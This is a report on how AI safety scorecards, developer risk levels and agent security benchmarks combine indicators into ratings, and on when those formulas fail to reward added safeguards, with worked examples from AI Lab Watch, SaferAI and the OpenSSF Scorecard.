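# Monotonicity failures in AI safety scorecards and lab risk ratings

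## How AI safety ratings are built and what monotonicity means

An AI safety rating is a number, letter or named level that summarizes how safe an AI company, model or agent is, or how dangerous it could be. Nonprofit groups grade companies, developers assign risk levels to their own models, and academic researchers score how well agents (AI systems that act through tools such as email or a payment service) resist attack. In each case, someone has to choose the rules for condensing a large body of evidence into a rating short enough for a headline or a regulation.

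Monotonicity is a property of those rules. Roughly, a rating is monotone if improving the thing it rates never makes the rating worse. Ratings can lack this property in ordinary ways. A company can add a safeguard (any measure meant to reduce risk from an AI system, whether a technical defence, a test, a policy or a commitment) and see its score drop or stay the same. The tools for finding such faults come from the study of composite indicators, which are single scores that combine several measurements. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* covers those that rank countries on matters such as industrial competitiveness and innovation. Nobody appears to have published an audit of AI safety scorecards for monotonicity.

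### Who publishes the ratings, and who uses them

Outside scorecards compare companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes its *AI Safety Index* (2026) twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator is one scored item, such as whether outside experts test a model before release. Seven experts read the evidence and give letter grades. The press treats the result much like a league table. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

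SaferAI, another nonprofit, scores only companies' published safety frameworks, which are their policies for finding and managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says such scores are useful to regulators checking frameworks against the law, investors judging their exposure, firms that build products on the models, and campaigners. It adds that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The details of a scoring rule matter mainly because, if companies adjust to their scores, they have a reason to do whatever raises those scores with little effort.

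Developers use their own risk levels for a different purpose, to decide which safeguards a model needs and when. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risk and the developer must provide stronger protection. OpenAI's levels are High and Critical, Microsoft's range from Low to Critical, and Google DeepMind's are called Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks.

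In a recent case, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the protections the company had strengthened in response, including stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of everything the model does in internal use. Lawmakers also rely on these levels. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework.

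Security scores for agents come mostly from academic benchmarks. The typical attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes when not under attack. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports both, with and without defences, and shows that defending against attacks can reduce benign utility. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 30.0% of the benign tasks undefended but 16.7% under "prompt sandwiching", a defence that restates the user's request after the outside text. Researchers use such figures to compare defences, and developers quote them when they release a model. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports the lowest (best) result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security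 firm Gray Swan.

### From evidence to grade

All of these ratings are built in roughly the same way. Someone gathers evidence, scores each indicator, puts the scores on a common scale, weights them, combines them and converts the result into a grade or level. Few ratings show every step. AI Lab Watch (2025), a now-discontinued scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, showed most of them. The Future of Life Institute dates the scorecard's last update to 15 September 2025.

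Stein-Perlman collected public information on what seven companies were doing, scored them on a list of criteria and grouped the criteria into seven categories. Every category had a percentage score and a weight, which reflected both its importance for safety and how much the criteria could reveal. The scores for Google DeepMind in July 2025 combine like this (the last column is a fresh calculation from the published figures):

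| Category | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 7.83 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 8% | 1.68 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 7.84 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 0.48 |
| Prep for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0.60 |
| Risk info sharing | 8% | 13% | 1.04 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 1.56 |
| Total | 100% | | 21.03 |

The site showed 21%. The aggregation rule, the formula that combines indicator scores into one score, is a weighted average, and the final conversion is just rounding.

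Other raters make different choices at every step, starting with the evidence. The Future of Life Institute relies on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. A benchmark relies on test runs, so its results depend on which attacks the researchers tried. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a defence called PIGuard cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. So an indicator can be wrong before anyone weights it. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* tells builders to expect to spend up to two-thirds of their time defining the concept and the indicators, which suggests that much of a rating is decided before any formula is applied.

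Metrics on a common scale need the same direction as well as the same unit. Attack success rate should be low and utility high, so a benchmark that combines them has to flip one, usually by using 1 minus the attack success rate. The Future of Life Institute converts letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides which matter most. The Institute then averages the reviewers' grades, and after that the domains. Risk levels often involve no arithmetic. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds in its framework and argues that they are more flexible while the science is young.

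These differences limit what an outsider can establish. Anyone can prove how a score responds to an improvement if the formula and weights are published. When reviewers don't state their weights, an outsider can still show that the rules allow an improvement to lower the score, but this doesn't show that it has happened.

The scores and weights in AI Lab Watch were largely judgment calls, and Stein-Perlman wrote on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." In comments on the forum post *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information, but defended the numbers as much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. The European Commission's *COIN 2023 Opening* (2023) distinguishes a composite indicator, which compiles individual indicators into a single score, from a scoreboard, which leaves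 them side by side. AI Lab Watch was both, and Stein-Perlman preferred the scoreboard.

One reader in the same discussion asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The question is fair but hard to answer, since 37% is not the share of anything in particular. Monotonicity requires only that a company's score go up when the company does better.

### The definitions

Write a company's or system's indicators as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, each turned so that higher is better. An aggregation rule F makes one number of them, and a grading step g makes that number into the published rating R:

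R(x) = g(F(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ))

Weak monotonicity means that improving one indicator while the others stay the same never lowers the rating. If x′ differs from x only in that x′ᵢ > xᵢ, then R(x′) ≥ R(x). Strict monotonicity means that the same improvement always raises the rating, so R(x′) > R(x).

The marginal reward of an indicator, ∂F/∂xᵢ, is how much the score changes per unit of a small improvement in that indicator. In a weighted average, it equals the indicator's weight. On AI Lab Watch, ten more points in risk assessment would have added 2.7 points to a company's total, while ten more in planning would have added 0.6.

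A flat region is a range in which an improvement leaves the published rating unchanged. Seven more points in planning would have raised Google DeepMind's average from 21.03 to 21.45, which still rounds to 21%, while two more points in risk assessment would have raised it to 21.57 and moved the site's figure to 22%. The unrounded average was strictly monotone, but the published percentage was only weakly monotone.

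Letter grades have much wider flat regions, and some are unavoidable. There are 13 grades from F to A+, so a letter that never falls can rise at most 12 times. If a company starts out poor on all 37 of the Future of Life Institute's indicators and fixes them one at a time, strict monotonicity would require 37 rises. At least 25 of the fixes must therefore leave the letter unchanged if it never falls, whoever does the grading. The Institute also prints the numerical average beside the letter, which helps distinguish companies with the same grade, such as OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, both a C. A developer's risk level can also stay flat because of how the level is defined. OpenAI defines its Critical level by what a model is capable of, so the protections around Astra did not take the model out of that level.

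One company or system dominates another if it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. A strictly monotone rating must rate the dominant one higher, because changing the weaker one's scores to match the stronger one's, one indicator at a time, never lowers the rating and raises it at least once.

In July 2025, Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI in all seven AI Lab Watch categories, so it would have ranked above OpenAI under any positive weights. Its overall lead over Google DeepMind, 27% to 21%, depended on the weights because Google DeepMind scored higher on scheming risk prevention, extreme security and planning. A rater who cared mostly about planning would have ranked Google DeepMind above Anthropic.

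### One agent, two safeguards

The following numbers are invented. A company runs an agent that books travel and pays invoices. Its engineers consider two safeguards: a filter that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it, and a confirmation step before any payment to a new account. Both are partial safeguards, meaning each removes only some of the risk it addresses.

One possible score is benign utility × (1 − attack success rate). The formula comes from *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), which calls it Net Resilient Performance and gives the example of 80% × 0.70 = 56%. ASB measures utility without attacks or defences. Comparing defences requires utility measured with the defence switched on, so that is the value used here.

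The company also tracks its own costs. In a month, the agent gets 1,000 legitimate tasks and 100 attacks. Each failed task costs the company $10, and each successful attack costs it $1,000.

| | Benign utility | Attack success rate | Score | Monthly loss (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 90% | 10% | 81.0 | 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000 |
| Filter | 80% | 4% | 76.8 | 2,000 + 4,000 = 6,000 |
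| Confirmation step | 89% | 6% | 83.7 | 1,100 + 6,000 = 7,100 |

The filter stops six in ten of the attacks that used to succeed and nearly halves the losses. But the agent with the filter scores lower than the undefended baseline, which is the same agent with no added safeguard.

At these values, the formula is strictly monotone in both indicators, so the score rises when utility rises or the attack success rate falls. But adding the filter changes both indicators at once, with opposite effects on the score, so "all else equal" no longer holds. A rule can be monotone in its indicators but not in safeguards, and people who read ratings mostly care about safeguards.

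The way the formula rewards small changes explains the rest. Starting from the undefended agent, raising utility by one point adds 0.9 points to the score, as does lowering the attack success rate by one point. For the company, a point of utility is ten tasks, worth $100, and a point of attack success is one attack, which costs $1,000, so it would give up as many as ten points of utility to lower the attack success rate by one.

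The example contains failures that are easy to confuse. In a reversal, the score falls when safety rises, as it does for the filter. In a flat region, the score stays the same when safety rises. For example, if a rater gave every score from 80 to 89 a B, the agent would get a B with or without the confirmation step, even though that step saves $3,900 a month.

The remaining failure is a misplaced reward, where the score rises more for the less useful improvement. Suppose the engineers tune the filter so that utility falls only to 86%. The filter now saves 5,600 dollars and scores 82.6, up 1.6 from the baseline. The confirmation step saves only 3,900 dollars but raises the score by 2.7, so a company that chases the score will build the less useful safeguard. A monotonicity test will not catch this, because both safeguards raise the score. Catching it requires an outside measure of what each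 improvement is worth, and for most of the risks that safety scorecards cover, nobody has figures as clear as these.

### When a falling score is correct

Real figures can resemble the invented ones. In *AutoDojo*, DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of its legitimate tasks without a defense, and fewer than 10% of the fixed attacks succeeded. With PIGuard as the defense, none of those attacks succeeded, but the model completed only 54.4% of its legitimate tasks. The multiplied score, which this report calculated from the benchmark's figures, falls from at least 80.6 (89.5 × 0.90) to 54.4.

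Whether that is a reversal depends on facts outside the score. At the invented company's prices, losing 35.1 points of utility means 351 failed tasks, which cost 3,510 dollars, so the defence would pay for itself only if it stopped more than about 3.5 attacks in every hundred. It may have done so against the fixed attacks, but it may not have against attackers who adapt, who still got through 8.2% of the time. If it did not, the defence deserves the lower score.

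Some safeguards even increase risk. Suppose the invented company's staff used to check every payment but stop once the filter is running because they assume it is enough. Successful attacks rise from 10 in a hundred to 14, and monthly losses reach 16,000 dollars (2,000 + 14,000). The risk has actually increased, so a rating that fell would be working properly. The benchmark would still show an attack success rate of 4%, because it tests the agent without the staff around it.

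## Which scoring formulas reward every added safeguard

In the travel-agent example, the filter lowered the score because it changed two indicators at once. Formulas can also fail when a new safeguard improves one indicator and changes nothing else. This case is easier to settle because the usual formulas are short enough that we can prove how they behave.

This section tests each formula on the same invented company. A rater scores the company on three equally weighted safeguards, from 0 (useless) to 100 (complete protection). At first, two have a strength of 80 and the third doesn't exist. The company then builds the third at a strength of 40. If the safeguards are layers that fail independently, and each stops a percentage of attacks equal to its strength, the share of attacks that get through falls from 4% (0.2 × 0.2) to 2.4% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6). The company is safer, so its score should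 go up, or at least not go down.

### What to ask of a formula

Weak and strict monotonicity both compare two values of an indicator, so a safeguard that doesn't exist yet needs a value too. The natural choice is 0, since having no safeguard is no better than having a useless one. If a rater leaves the entry blank instead, neither definition applies, and the worst failure described below comes from blank entries.

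A company's score should also depend only on its own indicators, not on which other companies the rater covers. This independence fails when raters rescale each indicator so that the best company gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Suppose company P has 60 for testing and 50 for security, Q has 50 and 70, and R has 40 and 40. After rescaling, Q's average is 0.75 and P's is 0.67. If the rater then adds a fourth company with 40 for testing and 100 for security, P's and Q's rescaled security scores fall to 0.17 and 0.50, and P now leads Q by 0.58 to 0.50, although neither company has changed. Rescaling can also hide progress, because the scores stay the same if every company improves by ten points on every indicator. Raters can avoid both problems by using fixed end points chosen in advance.

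The last requirement limits compensability, the degree to which a good score on one indicator can offset a bad score on another. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one indicator needed to make up for losing a point of another. In a fully compensatory formula, that rate is constant. On AI Lab Watch, for example, 4.5 points of planning always made up for one point of risk assessment (27% ÷ 6%), however bad the risk assessment already was. In a partially compensatory formula, the rate rises as the score on the weaker indicator falls. In a non-compensatory formula, the weakest indicator sets a limit on the overall score that improvements in other indicators cannot raise.

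The choice of formula matters mainly because of the incentives it creates. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out that when people treat a fully compensatory index as a target, they can raise it by making the easiest improvements, even while something more important gets worse. The OECD's handbook makes a related argument for the geometric mean, which rewards a country most for improving its low scores. How much compensation to allow is still a value judgment. Limiting it can conflict with strict monotonicity, because if the weakest safeguard alone sets the score, improving any other safeguard leaves the score unchanged.

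### Three kinds of mean

One formula covers the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. With positive weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the generalised mean is

S = (w₁x₁ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean and p = −1 the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, in which each indicator is raised to the power of its weight and the results are multiplied. Differentiating gives the marginal reward:

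∂S/∂xᵢ = wᵢ(S/xᵢ)^(1−p)

If all the indicators are above zero, every factor on the right is positive, so any small improvement raises the score. All three means are therefore strictly monotone in this case.

The weighted arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means differ in how fast the overall score S rises with a safeguard's score xᵢ. For the arithmetic mean, the rate is the safeguard's weight wᵢ, so a point adds the same amount whatever the safeguard's current score. The rate is wᵢS/xᵢ for the geometric mean and wᵢS²/xᵢ² for the harmonic mean, so both reward improvements to weaker safeguards more. With equal weights, if the third safeguard scores 40 and the other two score 80, the geometric mean rises twice as fast with the third score as with either of the others, and the harmonic mean rises four times as fast.

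On a scale that includes zero, the geometric and harmonic means are only weakly monotone, which means that adding a safeguard never lowers the score but may not raise it. Take a company that scores 80 on one safeguard and 0 on two missing ones. Its geometric mean is 0, because the formula multiplies the scores together. If it adds a second safeguard, even a perfect one, its score is still 0, and the score rises only when it adds the third. The harmonic mean divides by each score, so it is undefined when any score is 0, but raters can set it to 0 in that case because it approaches 0 as any score does.

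When a safeguard's strength is just above zero, the geometric mean has the opposite problem and rewards small improvements far too much. Raising the third safeguard from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 0 to 18.6. Raising it again from 1 to 2 more than offsets a drop in one of the strong safeguards from 80 to 41, since (41 × 80 × 2)^(1/3) = 18.7. On the layered picture, that trade would let almost three times as many attacks through, 11.6% instead of 4.0%. Monotonicity doesn't rule this out, because one indicator went up and another went down.

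### The price of a year of life

The best-known example of a monotonic scoring formula comes from the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme replaced the index's arithmetic mean with a geometric one, so that a country could no longer offset a weak result in one area with a strong result in another at a constant rate. The new index passes the monotonicity test because it rises whenever any of its parts rises, as long as none is at zero.

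But every index of this kind contains exchange rates. Dividing the marginal reward for a year of life expectancy by the marginal reward for a dollar of annual income per person gives the income that the index treats as equal to a year of life. With the 2010 end points, which put the bottom of the scales at 20 years and $163, it is

income × ln(income ÷ 163) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

In 2010, Zimbabwe's income per person was $176 and its life expectancy was 47 years. The implied value of an extra year of life was 176 × 0.077 ÷ 27, or about 50 cents. An arithmetic mean of the same rescaled indicators would have implied about $18. In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), the economist Martin Ravallion calculated the index's implied value as 51 cents for Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 for the richest countries. He warned that a poor country whose health system was collapsing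 could still improve its index with a little economic growth.

Zimbabwe's income was barely above the bottom of the scale, so its income indicator was close to zero and any increase in it raised the geometric mean sharply. The designers had chosen that mean to stop countries from neglecting one dimension, but in the poorest countries it let a small gain in income offset a large loss in health. A safety rater who adopts a geometric mean to stop companies from neglecting a category runs the same risk in any category where companies score near zero. Google DeepMind scored near zero on AI Lab Watch for misuse prevention and extreme security.

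### A product for grading safety frameworks

A product formula has already been raised as a way to score AI companies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes judging the companies' published policies on seven criteria, each graded from A to F. The criteria fall into three categories: effectiveness (whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it), adherence (whether the company will follow it) and assurance (whether outsiders can check).

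They advise against a single overall grade. One reason is that a framework with an F on credibility and robustness, the two effectiveness criteria, would not deserve praise for getting an A on everything else. They also expect readers to average the grades anyway, so in a footnote they offer a possible formula that puts more weight on some things and discourages low scores:

(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

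The product does discourage low scores, but the weights have no effect on the ranking. Multiplication can be done in any order, so the formula equals (weight 1 × weight 2 × weight 3) × Effectiveness × Adherence × Assurance. The product of the weights is the same for every framework, so it cancels in any comparison. Making the weight on effectiveness ten times as large multiplies every score by ten and does not change the ranking.

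When a formula multiplies category scores together, weights can change the ranking only if they are exponents. Suppose grades run from 0 for an F and 1 for an E up to 5 for an A. One framework gets a D for effectiveness and a B for both adherence and assurance, so it scores 2 × 4 × 4 = 32. Another gets a B for effectiveness, a C for adherence and a D for assurance, so it scores 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Multiplying each category by a weight scales both totals by the same factor, so the order stays the same. Squaring effectiveness changes the scores to 64 and 96, which puts the framework that would work better ahead.

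The ranking also depends on the numbers assigned to the letter grades, which the rubric doesn't specify. On a scale from 0 for an F to 5 for an A, multiplying the grades gives 0 for a framework with one F and two As, and 8 for a framework with three Ds. On a scale from 1 to 6, the same two frameworks score 36 and 27, so the order flips. With an arithmetic mean, raising every grade by one would not change the order. Alaga and colleagues had a sensible aim, but whether their formula achieves it depends on where the scale starts, which a rater could easily choose without thinking. If it starts at 0, an F in one category makes the whole score 0, and a company with that F gets no credit for improving anything else.

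### Weakest, strongest and good enough

Some ratings use the lowest indicator as the score instead of an average. This minimum rule is weakly monotone, because raising one number in a list can't lower the smallest number. It isn't strictly monotone, because some improvements leave the score unchanged. If a company's safeguards score 80, 80 and 40, making one of the stronger ones perfect leaves the overall score at 40. A small improvement to the weakest safeguard raises the overall score by the same amount, unless two are tied for weakest, in which case improving only one of them has no effect.

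Using the lowest safeguard score as the overall score can be right when three safeguards protect separate routes and attackers choose the easiest, because strengthening the best-defended route doesn't help much. But if every attack has to pass all three, the minimum leaves out the protection that the stronger safeguards add.

The maximum scores a company by its highest indicator. It is also weakly monotone, and it gives the example company 80 both before and after it adds the third safeguard. A company can raise its score only by exceeding its current highest indicator. The maximum is therefore a poor choice for most safety ratings, although it suits cases where any one of several measures is enough and the others add nothing.

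Threshold rules give credit only when an indicator passes a cut-off, so they ignore any change that doesn't cross it. Similarly, a poverty headcount includes everyone below the line without measuring how far below it they are. If the rater counts safeguards with a strength of at least 50, the company has two out of three both before and after the change. It would earn no credit for raising the third safeguard from 0 to 49, then full credit for reaching 50.

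One published example is Scorecard, an automated tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that scores each of an open-source project's security practices from 0 to 10. One check covers branch protection, the rules on who can change a project's main code and how. OpenSSF scores this check in tiers, and its 2024 documentation required a project to complete each tier before earning points from the next. Blocking forced overwrites and deletions earned 3 points. Requiring a reviewer's approval, along with some related settings, raised the total to 6, and requiring changes to pass an automated check raised it to 8.

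If a project's only maintainer requires every change to pass automated tests, the branch protection score doesn't change, because the review tier is incomplete. This follows from the scoring rule itself, so no data on how projects behave is needed to show it. According to the documentation, mandatory review isn't feasible for some projects with few active participants. The flat score may be deliberate, since tiers show maintainers what to do first, but maintainers who can't follow that order get no credit for the later steps.

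### Leaving out what is missing

All the formulas so far are at least weakly monotone. The average over available items is not, though it looks ordinary. The rater averages the safeguards the company has and skips any that it lacks or that nobody could assess. With two safeguards at 80 and the third missing, the example company scores 80. If it adds the third at 40, its score drops to (80 + 80 + 40) ÷ 3 = 66.7.

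In general, if a company averages S over items with total weight W, a new item with weight w and score x changes the average by

w(x − S) ÷ (W + w)

Adding a safeguard lowers a company's average whenever the safeguard scores below that average. A company averaging 30 gains from any safeguard scoring above 30, but a company averaging 80 loses from any scoring below 80, so the highest-scoring companies have the most reason to avoid partial safeguards. The company in the example could also get its 80 back by dropping the third safeguard or by no longer telling the rater about it.

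Scorecard's overall score is an average that weights each check by risk: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. When a check is inconclusive, Scorecard records −1. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) explains that a 0 would have lowered the project's overall score, and that the −1 avoids this.

A published result confirms that OpenSSF leaves checks scored −1 out of its average. In April, OpenSSF (2026) gave a project called setec 5.4 out of 10. The project had no releases, so the check for signed releases was scored −1. Of the other 17 checks, nine scored 10 and eight scored 0. The nine have a combined weight of 52.5 and all 17 have a combined weight of 97.5, so their weighted average is 525 ÷ 97.5 = 5.4, the same as the published score. Counting the missing check as 0 would have given 525 ÷ 105 = 5.0.

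Omitting the check is reasonable when a project has no releases, because it has nothing to sign. But −1 can also mean that a project hasn't adopted a practice at all. In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) examined Scorecard results for 146,951 packages on npm, the main library of JavaScript code. Three of the checks cover risky automated workflows, excessive permissions and unpinned dependencies (outside code that can change without warning). On these, they found that −1 meant the practice was absent and 0 meant the package had it but had set it up badly. Between 72% and 74% of the packages had a −1 on each check. Because the overall score omits a −1 but counts a 0, a package can score lower for adopting a practice badly than for not adopting it. The earlier rule favored absence even more, giving a full 10 to projects with no workflows or dependency information.

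A score that averages only the checks that apply to a project can fall when the project adds a safeguard. A hypothetical project has no automated workflows and averages 8.0 over the other checks, which have a total weight of 82.5. It adds its first workflow, to scan the code for security flaws, and the scanning check, which has a weight of 5, goes from 0 to 10. Three workflow checks now enter the average. The workflow avoids the most dangerous patterns, so it scores 10 on a check with a weight of 10. But its permissions are too broad and its dependencies are unpinned, so it scores 0 on two checks with weights of 7.5 and 5. The project's new score is (660 + 50 + 100) ÷ 105 = 7.7, which is 0.3 points lower than before it added scanning.

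Some of that loss may be fair, since attackers can exploit broad permissions. This calculation shows what can happen under the rule, but nobody has reported how often it does. The score can still be useful. Zahan and Williams found that packages with higher overall scores had fewer open vulnerabilities and updated their dependencies sooner, though the evidence on how quickly they replaced vulnerable dependencies was mixed.

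Scorecard can also reward withholding information from the scanner. Some branch protection settings are visible only to a scanner with administrator access. According to OpenSSF, if the scanner lacks that access, the check treats the requirements marked for administrators as met. A maintainer who grants the access can therefore lose points on those requirements but can't gain any.

One partial remedy is to publish the share of missing items beside the score. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) does this in comparing research software with Apache Software Foundation projects. Research software had a median score of 2.9 and a median share of inconclusive checks of 22%, while the Apache projects had 3.9 and 28%. Apache's larger share of inconclusive checks might have inflated its score. A rough calculation that counts all inconclusive checks as zeros cuts the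 medians to about 2.3 and 2.8, so Apache would probably still be ahead.

da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn of something similar one level up, where a ranking drops any country that fails a minimum standard. That gives a country with a poor record a reason to fail on purpose. They recommend giving it the lowest score and keeping it in the table.

### Seventeen methods on invented data

A review published in July 2026 sets out seven conditions for an index of national wellbeing. The indicators should define wellbeing, not merely be symptoms of it. The index should fall when wellbeing is less equally shared or when a country causes harm abroad. It should limit how much a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another, and it should not reward depleting what future generations will need. Gains should count for less once a country has enough of something, and no gain elsewhere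 should offset crossing an upper or lower limit.

The list doesn't include monotonicity, and its last condition conflicts with strict monotonicity. Once an indicator crosses its limit, the score is capped regardless of the others, so improving them may not raise it. The review describes its conditions as value judgments. A cap like this could make sense in safety ratings if a company has left its most dangerous model unprotected, but the rater would have to accept that some added safeguards wouldn't raise the score.

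The review then compares 17 methods on ten fictitious countries and five indicators. Thirteen of the 16 alternatives to the arithmetic mean produced rankings similar to its own, with rank correlations from 0.88 to 0.99 (1 would mean identical order). Changing the weights mattered about as much as changing the formula. Because the countries are invented and two have deliberately extreme profiles, these figures illustrate how the methods work but can't predict what would happen to a real scorecard.

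Even on real data, a high correlation between two formulas' rankings wouldn't show that they reward the same improvements, because the rankings reflect only countries' current scores. Country A came first under the arithmetic mean and second under the minimum. Its arithmetic mean would rise by 0.2 points for each point of improvement on any of the five indicators, but its minimum would rise only if it reduced its material footprint.

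One of the 17 methods, principal component analysis, breaks even weak monotonicity. It sets weights to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. In the invented data, countries with good social results tended to have bad environmental ones, so the method gave the environmental indicators negative weights, which meant that every improvement on them lowered a country's score. Country C came first even though it was the worst of the ten on both environmental indicators. A safety rater who derived weights from the data in this way could get the same result if, for example, companies with strong security tended to publish less.

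Penalties for imbalance can also cause reversals. The Adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto Index, which Italy uses in its official statistics, takes the mean of a country's indicators and subtracts their variance divided by the mean. Suppose a safety rater applied that formula directly to five safeguards that all score 20, and the company then raised one to 80. The mean rises from 20 to 32, but the penalty rises from 0 to 576 ÷ 32 = 18, so the score falls from 20 to 14.

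The official index first rescales every indicator to run from 70 to 130, which shrinks the penalty, and on that scale the same improvement raises the score from 82.0 to 86.9. A very small reversal is still possible. With four indicators at 70, raising the fifth from 125 to 130 lowers the score from 75.02 to 74.98. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues note that the result depends on the scale, and that on a scale from 0 to 1 the penalty can exceed the mean. The reversals here were calculated for this report from the published formula.

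### The formulas compared

The table assumes positive weights and fixed scales, and all seven rules satisfy independence under these assumptions. The last column gives the results for the company that has two safeguards at 80 and adds a third at 40. S is the score, and the threshold rule gives the percentage of safeguards with a strength of at least 50.

| Rule | Marginal reward | Never falls | Always rises | Compensation | Example |
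| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | wᵢ | Yes | Yes | Full | 53.3 → 66.7 |
| Geometric mean | wᵢS/xᵢ | Yes | Only without zeros | Partial | 0 → 63.5 |
| Harmonic mean | wᵢS²/xᵢ² | Yes | Only without zeros | Partial | 0 → 60.0 |
| Minimum | 1 for a sole weakest indicator, otherwise 0 | Yes | No | None | 0 → 40.0 |
| Maximum | 1 for a sole strongest indicator, otherwise 0 | Yes | No | One strong indicator offsets everything | 80.0 → 80.0 |
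| Threshold | 0, with a jump at the cut-off | Yes | No | Only between passes and fails | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| Mean over available items | wᵢ ÷ total weight counted, but a new item can lower the score | No | No | Full, among counted items | 80.0 → 66.7 |

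## Scoring published commitments: the SaferAI ratings

SaferAI uses weighted averages almost everywhere in scoring developers' safety frameworks, but it takes a maximum in two places and gives a zero for anything a company leaves out. The full table of scores is public, so an outsider can work out how each of these choices affects companies' scores.

Stelling and colleagues, who produced the ratings, read the frameworks of twelve developers and scored each on 65 criteria (SaferAI's word for indicators). They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A 0 means the framework doesn't mention the matter, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers think it takes more precision to distinguish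 no mention from a bare mention than to distinguish scores in the middle.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total: risk identification (which dangers the company looks for), risk analysis and evaluation (how much risk it will accept and which thresholds trigger action), risk treatment (the safeguards), and risk governance (who decides and who checks). Each dimension has weighted branches, most of which split again.

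Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score of a hypothetical framework that combines the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks.

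SaferAI updated these ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose index uses SaferAI's indicators but not its scores. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all revised their frameworks that April. The earlier figures are therefore more useful for understanding how the method behaves than for judging the companies' current standing.

### The formula is sound

A weighted average is strictly monotone, and so is an average of such averages. Of the 65 criteria, 59 reach the total through averages alone. The other six pass through one of two maximums, which are weakly monotone. So under the published rules, raising one criterion score while the rest stay the same never lowers the total, whatever the scores are.

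The total is still only weakly monotone, because a company that improves a provision without reaching the next of the seven levels gains nothing. SaferAI also rounds totals to whole percentages, which can hide small gains. The levels are unevenly spaced, so going from 25% to 50% adds two and a half times as much as going from 0 to 10%.

If adding a safeguard lowers a company's rating, the problem must be in how the framework's text is converted into the 65 scores. The two maximums can't cause such a drop, but they can prevent a real improvement from raising the rating.

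### Outside checks that earn nothing

The first maximum covers containment, meaning the security measures that stop someone from stealing a model. Three criteria feed into it: how precisely the framework defines the measures (a), what evidence shows that they are sufficient (b), and how strong the outside verification is (c). The containment score is

max(0.6a + 0.4b, c)

(The appendix lists the weight on a as 35%, but only 60% reproduces the published scores. For example, Amazon's 90% and 50% give 54 + 20 = 74%.) The same formula also applies to safeguards against misuse of a deployed model.

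A developer with full marks for outside verification gets 100% on the whole branch, so adding internal evidence can't raise its score. Stelling and colleagues deliberately let developers reach the same objective by different paths, and they argue that outside auditing can hold a company to account even without firm public commitments. This could matter for security, where a company may have good reasons to show its defences only to an auditor.

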